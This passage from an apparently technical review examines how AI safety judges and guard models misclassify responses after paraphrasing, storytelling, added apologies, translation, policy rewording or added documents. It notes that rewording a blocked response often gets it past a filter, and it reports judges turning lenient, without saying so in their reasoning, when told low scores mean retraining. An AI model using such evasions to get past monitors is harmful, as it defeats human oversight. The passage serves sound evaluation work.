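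The shift matters most when an evaluator compares models with different writing styles. The HarmBench classifier marked 55% of the original responses as unsafe, but only 39% when the same content was rewritten as stories. A model that tends to answer in narrative form would therefore look much safer than one that answers plainly. With Llama Guard, the rate rose from 54% to 58%, so the same model would look slightly less safe.

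Bullet points had little effect on any of the four models, and the news style clearly affected only the HarmBench classifier. A judge that passes a test with one style can therefore still fail with another. Eiras and colleagues also found that adding text to a response could cause more errors than restyling it. In the worst cases, the added text made a guard model miss every unsafe response.

### Paraphrases and confident scores

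Pinneri and Louizos tested ordinary paraphrases, a smaller change of style than storytelling, on two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements that includes subtle hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, responded to the prompts, paraphrased its responses and filtered out paraphrases that it classified as changing the meaning.

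The guard models' scores ran from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original responses into three bands by score and counted a response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases got a different verdict.

| Guard model | Flipped, original score 0–0.25 | Flipped, 0.25–0.75 | Flipped, 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
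| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Confident "safe" verdicts almost never flipped, while confident "unsafe" verdicts flipped between a third and three quarters of the time. In a live filter, rewording a blocked response would therefore often get it through.

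These rates are high because a response counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict. If each paraphrase has an independent 10% chance of doing so, a response with ten paraphrases has a 65% chance of at least one flip. The rates therefore can't be compared with those from experiments that use one altered version per response.

The bands also have very different sizes. Pinneri and Louizos don't state how many responses each band contains, but we can estimate the numbers from the reported flip rates. When they split the same results at the threshold of 0.5, the six flip rates for responses scored as unsafe all match fractions with denominators below 60, such as 31 of 39 for Llama Guard 1B and 13 of 22 for Llama Guard 8B. This would be very unlikely if the groups contained hundreds of responses. In contrast, Granite Guardian's flip rate of 0.06% in the confidently safe band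 requires at least about 1,500 responses.

The high rates probably come from a few dozen responses per model. For Llama Guard 8B, with 22 responses scored as unsafe and about 1,500 as safe, only about 1.4% of all responses would have flipped.

Selection may explain part of the contrast between the bands. Sorting responses by the judge's score has a similar effect to choosing test items by its verdicts, which the previous section warned against. When nearly everything scores as safe, the few responses that score as unsafe will include some whose exact wording happened to produce a low score. Paraphrases of those responses will tend to score higher, like most of the dataset. Sorting the responses by human labels would avoid this.

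### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

Some flips may be correct because the paraphrase changed the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted as equivalent had been rated as very similar. A stricter confidence cutoff raised this share to 92%, but Qwen then found fewer than 7% of the truly equivalent pairs.

Precision was probably higher in the experiment itself, because the paraphrases came from a model told to preserve the meaning, whereas only about a quarter of the pairs in the standard set were very similar. If 80% of the paraphrases preserved the meaning, the same filter would be about 96% precise. This optimistically assumes that Qwen can detect a failed paraphrase as easily as an unrelated sentence.

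Some of the published examples are doubtful. For instance, Llama Guard 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90, but the two don't mean quite the same thing, because the second allows authorised people in.

A smaller test avoids this doubt. Pinneri and Louizos collected hand-written refusals in styles from formal apologies to pirate talk, and placed each one after a range of prompts. All of these responses are safe because they provide nothing harmful. Llama Guard 8B's average score was above 0.95 for every wording. But for 12 of the 19 alternatives to the standard refusal, the score was more than 0.9 lower on at least one prompt, which put it far below the threshold. These are clear mistakes, though the high averages mean they were rare. The model may have been influenced by the prompt, which it receives along with the response.

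### Training a guard model to give consistent scores

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to score paraphrases alike. The method needs no human labels. For each set of $n$ paraphrases with scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it chooses a target score $\hat{p}$ and adjusts the model to reduce the average distance from that target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i - \hat{p}\right|$$

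The choice of target matters. Training towards the mean, the obvious choice, raised scores and made the models more likely to call any response safe. This moved them towards the judge that always says "safe" and never flips. Flips became rarer, but accuracy fell by about 1 point on BeaverTails, a dataset of responses with human safety labels.

Pinneri and Louizos therefore converted the scores to log-odds and chose the target based on their distribution. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which keeps it near the less safe majority. If a few score much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

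With this target, the average flip rate across the three bands fell from 36% to 15%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six models, usually by 1 to 3 points, and barely changed for the sixth.

The average across bands is a poor summary, though, because it gives a band with a few dozen responses the same weight as one with well over a thousand. It also changes when responses move between bands. Temperature scaling cut the untrained models' average from 36% to 21% without changing any verdicts.

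The results split at the threshold of 0.5 don't have the second problem, since temperature scaling leaves them unchanged.

| Guard model | Scored unsafe: flipped before → after training | Scored safe: flipped before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.54% → 1.59% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.29% → 2.90% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.48% → 2.33% |
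| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.28% → 3.63% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.09% → 1.78% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.84% → 3.56% |

Training made "unsafe" verdicts more stable for all six models but "safe" verdicts less stable for five of them. Because the models judged most responses safe, the total number of responses with a flipped verdict probably rose for most models. For example, if Llama Guard 1B scored 1,500 responses and called 39 unsafe before training and 87 afterwards, the number with a flipped verdict would rise from about 50 to about 73. These totals are approximate because the group sizes are inferred from the percentages.

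Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the judge is used. A filter that blocks harmful responses benefits from stable "unsafe" verdicts, even if its verdicts on harmless text sometimes flip. Someone comparing two models' unsafe rates benefits less, because extra flips among thousands of safe responses can change the rate as much as a few flips among the unsafe ones.

Pinneri and Louizos also tried four styles that the models had not met in training: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Even confident "safe" verdicts were fragile under these styles. Before training, Granite Guardian 2B changed its verdict on 49% of the responses it had confidently judged safe, compared with under 1% for ordinary paraphrases. Training reduced flips among confident "unsafe" verdicts for all six models, but increased them among confident "safe" verdicts for three.

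The effect on calibration was also mixed. Expected calibration error fell by more than a quarter for both Llama Guard models, but rose from 4.7% to 8.9% for the smaller Granite Guardian model and from 8.7% to 12.7% for the larger one. ShieldGemma 2B ended with the lowest average flip rate, 6.5%, but it classified only 49% of BeaverTails responses correctly.

### Apologies in pairwise comparisons

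Refusals usually begin with an apology, so a judge could learn to treat apologetic wording as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this cue and four other superficial ones, using the 11 pairwise judges and the pairs of responses from their repeatability test. The judges could also declare a tie.

One test paired each response with a copy that had the cue added. For the apology cue, the copy began with a sentence such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and was otherwise unchanged. If the original was a list of conspiracy tweets, the copy still contained all of them, so the right answer was a tie. The result is the share of comparisons in which the judge called the altered copy safer, minus the share in which it chose the original.

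A second test was closer to normal use. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired responses from two different models, added the cue to all of one model's responses, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the 11 judges.

| Cue | Net preference between near-identical copies | Shift in a model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | −49% to +97% | −8 to +15 points |
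| Invented source | −48% to +2% | −8 to 0 points |
| Longer wording | −25% to +8% | −2 to 0 points |
| Closing offer of help | −17% to +10% | −1 to +2 points |
| Being listed first | −36% to +64% | −29 to +18 points |

GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest preference for apologies, reported as 97% in the results table and 98% in the abstract. Nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic copy by at least 39 percentage points, while Command R preferred the copy without an apology. When judges compared responses from different models, the order of the responses mattered more than any wording.

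Longer wording had almost no effect on win rates, contrary to the common belief that language-model judges favour long answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that earlier studies confused length with quality because the longer answers also contained more information. Their own rewrites were meant to add words without adding information.

Agreement with human preferences was a poor predictor of robustness. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, 71%, but also a 66% preference for apologies. Command R Plus agreed with people only 62% of the time but almost always rated near-identical copies as ties, although a judge that answered "tie" to everything would also pass that test.

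### Why a 97% preference isn't a 97% flip rate

A small difference in score can decide a pairwise comparison, but it changes a safe-or-unsafe verdict only if the score crosses a threshold. Suppose a judge scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, and adding an apology to a response always lowers its score by 0.02. If the judge compares each response with its apologetic copy, it will pick the copy every time, a net preference of 100%. But with a threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes only for the few responses that originally scored between 0.50 and 0.52.

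The same preference could also occur with a much higher flip rate. If the apology lowered every score by 0.4, the judge would still prefer the copy 100% of the time, but every unsafe verdict with a score below 0.9 would flip. The pairwise result therefore shows the direction of the effect but almost nothing about its size.

Win rates can't be converted into the number of responses that cross the threshold either. They depend on how close the two models' responses were before the change, and a win rate could shift by 15 points while every response stays on the same side of the threshold. The judge also performs a different task in a pairwise prompt. When it compares two nearly identical texts, the apology is the only visible difference, so the apology may attract more attention than it would in a single response.

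Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's results are therefore good evidence that apologies influence judges, and a good reason to include apologies in tests of pointwise judges. Estimating the effect on a safety rate would require running those judges on each response with and without the apology.

### When a translated response gets a different verdict

A verdict that changes after translation may mean that the judge reads the new language less well, that the translation altered the response, or that the people who set the correct labels apply a different standard in that language. Experiments so far only partly separate these explanations.

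Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Google Translate to translate English requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu, then asked six judges the same questions about each version. For answers to requests about violence and similar harms, each judge's safety verdicts agreed across languages 85% to 97% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.37 for Command A to 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

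The judges were more consistent about whether an answer was a refusal, with alphas from 0.86 to 0.99 on the same texts. Serious translation errors would probably have made those verdicts less consistent too, so translation alone is unlikely to explain the lower consistency on safety. This argument is limited because refusals use stock phrases that are easy to translate, while a harmful detail may depend on a single word.

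The researchers compared Gemini's verdicts on English and Hindi versions of advice about matters such as credit scores and visas. In one case, neither version included a warning, but Gemini marked the Hindi version unsafe for lacking one and the English version safe. This is more direct evidence that the inconsistency came from the judge, because the omission was the same in both languages.

Agreement between the six judges also fell in some languages. On the safety of answers about violence, alpha was 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu, but raw agreement fell only from 92.0% to 90.3%. If the Telugu verdicts had contained the same mix of safe and unsafe labels as the English ones, the formula for alpha would have given about 0.52. Roughly half of the drop therefore came from more disagreement and half from a more uneven mix of labels.

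The same study tested rewording in English, with ten edited versions of each answer to a request for regulated advice. Gemini's safety verdicts agreed across these versions 78% of the time, compared with 87% across translations. But some edits made an endorsement stronger or more cautious. A confident recommendation about a loan can be less safe than a hedged one, so some of the changed verdicts may have been right. The judges also ran at default temperatures, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues didn't measure how often verdicts change when the same answer is judged again, so an unknown part of the disagreement is noise.

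### Evidence from English and Korean

Human labels in both languages would help to settle whether the judge is at fault. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), from the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, collected some of these labels for a benchmark of 1,235 attempts to elicit dangerous information. They used professional translators. For prompts that mention specific places or institutions, they also swapped American references for Korean ones, so they could vary the language and the setting separately.

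Each prompt has its own list of yes-or-no questions about harmful details in the response. Two people answered 1,489 of these questions for responses in the different versions. They agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.874. Lee and colleagues then tested 24 judge configurations in every possible group of three, with each group deciding by majority vote. The best group's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, depended on the version:

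| Language | Setting | F1 of the best group |
|---|---|---|
| English | Original | 0.882 |
| Korean | Original | 0.810 |
| English | Korean | 0.852 |
| Korean | Korean | 0.855 |

Of the two Korean rows, only the direct translation is lower than the English rows. Both should be lower if the judges simply read Korean less well. Korean text about an American setting may be harder to judge than Korean text about Korea, or the translation may read less naturally. Each row also shows only the best of 2,024 groups tested on a small labelled set, so differences of a few hundredths could be chance.

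Another weakness of F1 here is that it depends on the proportion of items that are harmful. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has an F1 of 0.91 if 40% of the items are harmful and 0.86 if 20% are. The models that Lee and colleagues tested gave less harmful answers in Korean, so a judge with the same error rates in every language would have a lower F1 in Korean. Reporting false negative and false positive rates separately for each language would remove this ambiguity.

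The responses also differ, because the tested models answered the Korean prompts in Korean instead of having their English answers translated. This design is realistic, but we can't calculate a flip rate from it because no response appears in both languages.

The quality of the judging matters for the main finding. On prompts without any national setting, the average harm score was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, on a 0-to-100 scale. A judge that is less sensitive in Korean could produce a gap of that size. If 40% of the questions deserved a "yes" in both languages, a drop in sensitivity from 0.90 in English to 0.66 in Korean would lower the measured rate of "yes" answers by 9.6 points.

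Lee and colleagues checked this by comparing human scores on 97 tasks. All five models they checked had lower harm scores in Korean, and the difference was statistically significant for two. The judges are therefore unlikely to have created the whole gap, but these results don't establish that its true size is 10 points.

Lee and colleagues also repeated the experiment with plain requests, without the role-play and other tricks. The gap between the languages shrank to about 1 point. They think the original tricks worked less well in Korean because their writers had refined them on models built mainly for English speakers. That is plausible, but the scoring also changed. A single model classified each response as a refusal or not, instead of three judges answering detailed questions.

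It is harder to check whether the two human annotators applied the same standard in both languages. Their high agreement means that their standards were similar, but both could have been stricter in one language. The questions also changed when the team translated them and replaced American place names with Korean ones.

A stronger design would start from the same responses and have bilingual annotators label both versions. If their labels match and the judge's verdicts don't, the discrepancy comes from the judge. Researchers could also translate the Korean text back into English and run the judge again. If the verdict returns to its original value, that suggests the judge has difficulty with Korean, while a verdict that stays changed suggests that the translation altered something in the response.

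### What juries fix

A jury, which takes the majority vote of several judges, might compensate for the weaknesses of single judges, but only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of unsafe responses independently, the jury misses about 10%, but if all three miss the same responses, it misses 20%.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built one jury from the larger models, one from the smaller models, and a third from three models with complementary biases. In the third jury, Llama 3 70B tended to pick the response listed first and Claude 3 Sonnet the one listed second, while most cues had little effect on Command R Plus. This jury was the most robust of the three and much less sensitive to the cues than typical single judges, but it still had some bias towards apologies and some position bias.

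Some preference for apologies remained because nearly all of the judges shared it. Voting also did little to improve accuracy. The three juries agreed with human preferences 70% or 71% of the time, compared with 71% for the best single judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose the third jury using the judges' results in the same tests, so it might do worse on new data or against a cue that nobody had measured.

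Juries have a more basic problem if their members disagree about what "safe" means. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, agreement between the six judges (alpha) on the safety of regulated advice was close to zero in every language, though the published figures for French and Farsi are identical, which suggests that one was copied by mistake. One judge objected to such advice in principle and the others mostly did not. The result of a vote therefore depends on who is on the jury, and adding more judges won't show which position matches the evaluator's policy. It would help more if the policy stated whether such advice is allowed.

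In the Korean study, the best three-judge jury was only slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 alone. The best of the 2,024 possible juries had an overall F1 of 0.831 and a kappa of 0.736 against human labels, compared with 0.824 and 0.725 for Claude Opus 4.5. With so many juries to choose from, we would expect at least one to look slightly better by luck.

The jury's bigger advantage was that it always returned a verdict. Claude Opus 4.5 refused to judge some of the dangerous material and judged only 77% of the items. If a judge is more likely to refuse the most harmful responses, its accuracy on the rest may be a poor guide to its usefulness. A jury wasn't the only way to avoid missing verdicts, though. Some other single judges had nearly complete coverage, and o4-mini judged every item with an F1 of 0.823.

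A jury chosen on one kind of text can also do badly on another. The jury with the best F1 on the original English prompts, 0.882, fell to 0.754 on Korean text with a Korean setting. Lee and colleagues instead chose a jury whose F1 stayed between 0.783 and 0.864 across all four versions. This makes sense for evaluations that compare languages, where a jury that performs similarly in every language is more useful than one that excels only in English.

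### Typing and speech-recognition errors

None of the studies in this section added typing errors, random character changes or speech-recognition errors to the responses. The layout tests in RAND's harness changed only spacing and indentation. Pirate talk is a little closer to this kind of noise because it has unusual spellings, but it also changes vocabulary and tone, and any of the three could cause a flip.

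Results for paraphrases may not hold for noise such as typing errors. A paraphrase usually consists of common words in a normal order, whereas a typing error can turn a common word into a string that the model has rarely seen and that the tokenizer may break into several pieces. Even if only 1% of characters are wrong, a 200-word response with an average of five letters per word will contain about ten damaged words. A judge that relies on a few telling terms could miss harm if the errors fall on those terms.

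Speech recognition tends to replace a word with another real word that sounds similar, so the transcript can read well but mean something else. If software transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams", safe medical advice may become dangerous, and a judge would be right to change its verdict. Annotators should therefore label the transcript that the judge reads, not the original recording.

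A useful experiment would add errors at several levels and measure the judge's false negative and false positive rates at each level. People would also need to read the noisy versions, because at some point a harmful instruction becomes too garbled to follow and "safe" may be the correct verdict.

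## Experiments that change the safety policy or the surrounding context

Rewording a response can change how harmful it is, so some of the changed verdicts in those experiments may have been correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the response fixed and changing the other text the judge reads, such as the policy, documents attached to the user's question, or notes about the evaluation.

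### Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning

Weng and colleagues asked judges to apply a six-rule policy to transcripts of AI agents at work. One rule forbids sharing user data beyond what the user authorised.

Weng and colleagues took 300 transcripts from the ASSEBench benchmark and 200 from the R-Judge benchmark. Each ASSEBench transcript has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. The researchers called a transcript clear if its two labels matched and ambiguous if they differed, and sampled 150 of each. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 transcripts, and the other judges read 200 to 300.

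A language model wrote the three kinds of equivalent rewrite mentioned earlier, which restructured sentences, used synonyms or put exceptions first. It also wrote two kinds that could legitimately change some verdicts. One weakened "must not" to "should avoid", and the other put safe behaviour first.

Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the strength of the obligation, the exceptions, and the default verdict in doubtful cases. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% of the rewrites meant to be equivalent passed, and the model rewrote the rest until they passed too.

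This check is stricter than most, but it leaves some doubt about whether all the rewrites are equivalent. In one published example, the synonym version replaces "authorization" with "consent", although a court can authorise the release of someone's data without their consent. The paper also reports annotating 500 pairs, but 500 transcripts with three equivalent rewrites each would need 1,500 pairs. Its claim that annotators certified every rewrite can be true only if many transcripts shared the same rewrites.

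### How many verdicts flipped

The middle four columns give excess flip rates, meaning the flip rate minus the baseline. The last column gives the raw flip rate when a strict policy replaced a lenient one or vice versa.

| Judge | Baseline flip rate | Sentences restructured | Synonyms | Exceptions first | All three | Strict vs lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
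| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues report that equivalent rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts above baseline. That figure is for DeepSeek when the rewrite put exceptions first (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 14.6%), but their table includes a higher value, 10.4%, for Gemini when the rewrite restructured sentences. The three rewrites combined had a statistically significant effect on Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. GPT-5.4-mini's low figure may partly reflect the mismatched baseline described earlier.

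In one case, an agent republished material from a public health website. Human annotators labelled the transcript safe under both standards, and DeepSeek did too in all three runs that used the original policy. When the policy listed its exceptions first, DeepSeek called the transcript unsafe and cited the rule on private or confidential information, even though the material was already public.

Gemini also returned answers that a program couldn't read in 153 of 735 comparisons. Counting each of these comparisons as a flip would raise its excess flip rate from 7.6% to 26.6%. Unreadable answers are a problem, but they aren't changed verdicts, so reporting them separately from flips is more informative.

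The judges' verdicts mostly flipped on different transcripts. For every pair of judges, both verdicts flipped on fewer than 20% of the transcripts where at least one did. A jury of several judges might therefore cancel out many of these flips, although Weng and colleagues didn't test one.

Irrelevant text in the policy had a smaller effect. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and timestamps, each of the four smaller judges changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of its verdicts, and some of those changes were probably noise. But 35 of the 43 changes were from safe to unsafe, so the extra text probably made the judges slightly stricter.

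### Switching from a strict to a lenient policy

Weng and colleagues tested whether the judges were ignoring the policy by giving them two versions with the same six rules but different thresholds. Under the strict version, the judges were to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and under the lenient one, they were to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

The five judges took the policy into account. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe.

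Weng and colleagues' results suggest that the smaller judges follow the policy's overall strictness, though its wording can still change several percent of their verdicts. For Gemini, the threshold change flipped more than three times as many verdicts as the most disruptive equivalent rewrite, and for GPT-5.4-mini about twenty times as many. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to meaningful changes and meaningless rewrites "with comparable strength" and can't tell them apart.

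A smaller effect also appeared in a third benchmark, ATBench, where the combined excess flip rate ranged from −0.9% for GPT-5.4-mini to 3.0% for DeepSeek.

### Flips on clear cases and the frontier judge

A judge's flips on ambiguous transcripts may be excusable, since people disagree about those too. Weng and colleagues therefore counted each judge's flips on clear transcripts under equivalent rewrites, which they call unreasonable flips. These made up 18% to 43% of all flips for the four smaller judges.

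An unreasonable flip can still correct an error. In one of the paper's examples, an agent correctly refuses an illegal request, but the judge labels the refusal unsafe in every run with the original policy. After the policy's exceptions are moved to the front, the verdict changes to safe, which is the better answer.

For GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, equivalent rewrites caused no flips beyond its baseline, yet 31% of its flips were unreasonable. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that greater capability doesn't remove the problem.

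Noise can explain it. The 31% is a share of flips, and it doesn't subtract the flips that would have happened on identical input. Suppose wording had no effect on a judge and its random flips were spread evenly. Three of the five rewrites were equivalent, and about two thirds of this judge's ASSEBench transcripts were clear, so the expected share of unreasonable flips would be

$$\frac{3}{5} \times \frac{2}{3} = 40\%$$

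The observed 31% is therefore not evidence that wording affected GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts. The verdicts were still unstable, since 6.3% changed between identical runs, but this is a separate problem with its own remedy, such as taking a majority vote over several runs.

The same calculation gives 40% for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek but 30% for GPT-5.4-mini, because half of its ASSEBench transcripts were ambiguous. GPT-5.4-mini's low share of unreasonable flips, 18%, may come partly from this mix of transcripts. These expected values are rough, since random flips probably occur more often on ambiguous cases.

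The excess flip rate on clear transcripts alone is better evidence because it subtracts the noise. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all significantly above zero. So wording seems to change the smaller judges' verdicts even on cases where people's labels agree.

### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their three tests into a Policy Invariance Score, from 0 to 1. If $E$ is the excess flip rate over all equivalent rewrites (with negative values set to zero), $D$ is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction and $U$ is the share of unreasonable flips, then

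$$\text{PIS} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - S\,[\,0.4E + 0.3(1-D) + 0.3U\,]\big), \qquad S = 5$$

They call a judge robust if it scores at least 0.8, moderate from 0.6, fragile from 0.4 and unreliable below that.

For DeepSeek, $E$ is 0.035, $D$ is 1 and $U$ is 0.43. The terms in the brackets add up to about 0.144, and multiplying by 5 gives a deduction of 0.72 and a score of 0.28. About 90% of that deduction comes from the share of unreasonable flips, the component that doesn't correct for noise. This component also dominates the scores of Claude Haiku and both GPT models.

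The next table shows the scores recalculated with a scale of 1 instead of 5, and then with the original scale but no weight on unreasonable flips. In the last column, the other two weights keep their ratio and add up to 1. Gemini has a range because some of its answers were unreadable.

| Judge | Published score | Scale of 1 | No weight on unreasonable flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
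| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.54 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.03–0.41 | 0.81–0.88 | 0.24–0.78 |

Changing the scale does not change the judges' ranking, but it can change their labels. Weng and colleagues chose a scale of 5 because it put the worst result near zero. They claim that judges differ by more than a factor of 20, based on results of 0.70 and 0.03. With a scale of 1, those two results would differ by a factor of less than 1.2, and every judge would count as robust.

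Weng and colleagues ranked the four smaller judges under 2,000 random sets of weights. GPT-5.4-mini came first in nearly every one, so the ranking doesn't depend much on the exact weights, but varying the weights doesn't test whether a component measures the right thing. If the unreasonable flips are excluded, GPT-5.6-sol rises from 0.54 to a perfect score and overtakes GPT-5.4-mini.

The score also can't detect a judge that responds too little to its policy, because the component $D$ measures only the direction of the flips. A judge that changes one verdict in 200 when the policy becomes lenient still gets the maximum $D$ if that verdict goes from unsafe to safe.

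The scores also varied over time and between policies. When Weng and colleagues later repeated the test with the same number of runs, DeepSeek scored 0.48 instead of 0.28, which moved it from unreliable to fragile. The provider may have updated the model. DeepSeek scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.64 under a second policy based on ASSEBench's categories. GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate was the lowest of the four smaller judges under the first policy, at 1.1%, and the highest under the second, at 6.1%. A single score therefore can't describe a judge under every policy, and Weng and colleagues recommend testing each judge with the policy it will use.

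### The Judge Card

The score is one line of a longer reporting form, which Weng and colleagues call a Judge Card. The card also records:

- the judge's version and the date of the test
- the policy and the transcripts
- the temperature, the required answer format and the number of unreadable answers
- the baseline flip rate and the number of identical runs behind it
- the excess flip rate for each type of rewrite, with confidence intervals
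- the number of strict-to-lenient flips in each direction
- how the flips divide between clear and ambiguous cases.

These details are more useful than the score. A reader who distrusts the weights can ignore them, and the version and date help explain a result like DeepSeek's second score.

### Adding retrieved documents

Many chatbots search for relevant documents and add them to the user's question before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If a judge screens the combined text, the documents are part of its input.

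She and colleagues tested how this affects three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models from OpenAI. They added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and collected 54,179 responses to the expanded requests from eight models. Each judge classified every response twice, once with the plain request and once with the expanded one.

For requests, the added passages flipped between 3% and 24% of verdicts, depending on the judge, with an average of 10.9%. For responses, they flipped between 5% and 15%, with an average of 8.4%. A judge's stability on one task poorly predicted its stability on the other. The smaller gpt-oss model, for example, was the second most stable on requests but the least stable on responses.

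On requests, the passages mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe", raising the average false negative rate by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, 24%. About nine in ten of its flips changed a correct "unsafe" to "safe", so its false negative rate rose by about 19 points.

She and her colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless requests from two datasets designed to provoke false alarms. About 14% of the verdicts on these requests flipped, but two thirds of the flips were corrections, again because the verdicts moved towards "safe". A lower threshold for requests with documents might undo some of this shift, as it did in the earlier example where all scores fell together.

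For responses, the flips did not lean strongly in either direction. In a hand-labelled sample of 200, 46.5% went from safe to unsafe, so many flips could cancel out in the overall unsafe rate.

The presence of extra text seems to affect verdicts more than its length or topic does. One passage caused most of the effect. The smaller gpt-oss model changed 12.4% of its verdicts on responses when one passage was added and 15.5% when eight were added. Random passages also changed verdicts, though slightly fewer than relevant ones did when four of the five judges assessed responses.

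She and colleagues set the temperature to 0 but report no baseline flip rate, so noise may account for part of the smaller figures. It is unlikely to explain a flip rate of 24%.

Neither of the two remedies tested solved the problem. Longer reasoning reduced the larger gpt-oss model's flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on responses, while the smaller model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Instructing the judges to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips on responses for all five judges and on requests for three. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips on requests were new mistakes.

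A simpler solution is to leave the documents out of the judge's input, as She et al. did in their comparison condition. This works when the policy concerns only harmfulness, but a judge that also checks whether an answer is faithful to its sources would still need the documents.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

A judge's prompt may also contain information about the evaluation itself. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when told what will happen to the model under evaluation. Three older open models each judged 1,520 responses under four conditions, for 18,240 judgments in total.

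The baseline prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant. The other three each added a short note that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be removed from use, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users. The responses included refusals, good answers, subtly harmful answers and openly harmful ones.

The largest effect Gupta and colleagues highlight was on subtly harmful responses to HarmBench requests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, classified 33.1% of these responses as unsafe at baseline and 23.3% after the note about deployment. They had expected the note to make judges stricter, since approving a harmful model for millions of users would be dangerous.

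The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts in the unsafe rate of −2.2 to −3.5 points for each combination of judge and note, but their detailed results for HarmBench and WildGuard give averages of −0.3 to −2.6 points. They also count 58 of the 72 results as zero or negative, while the tables contain 56. In the tables, the unsafe rate fell in 46 results, did not change in 10 and rose in 16.

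The effect also depended on the dataset. For subtly harmful responses, the average shift was −5.9 points on HarmBench and −1.3 on WildGuard.

Some of the largest shifts may be partly due to chance. The reasoning model ran at a temperature of 0.6, and the study has no baseline of repeated runs. If 20% of the model's verdicts changed between identical runs, the unsafe rate for 150 responses would shift by more than 7 percentage points in about one in twenty comparisons.

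It is also unclear whether the consequences caused the shift. The baseline prompt had no extra note, so any added text might have had the same effect. A note of similar length about something harmless would have tested this. Threats and rewards both made judges more lenient, which fits this explanation.

The judges also had no policy to apply, since their prompt asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe without defining either word. In the baseline condition, Qwen2.5-72B labeled 77% of refusals to ordinary questions unsafe, probably because it treated unhelpfulness as a fault. The added notes mentioned safety monitoring or safety scores, so they may have changed how the judges interpreted the question.

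Gupta and colleagues also searched the reasoning model's written reasoning for mentions of the consequences. They report none in 4,560 judgments and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning wouldn't reveal the bias.

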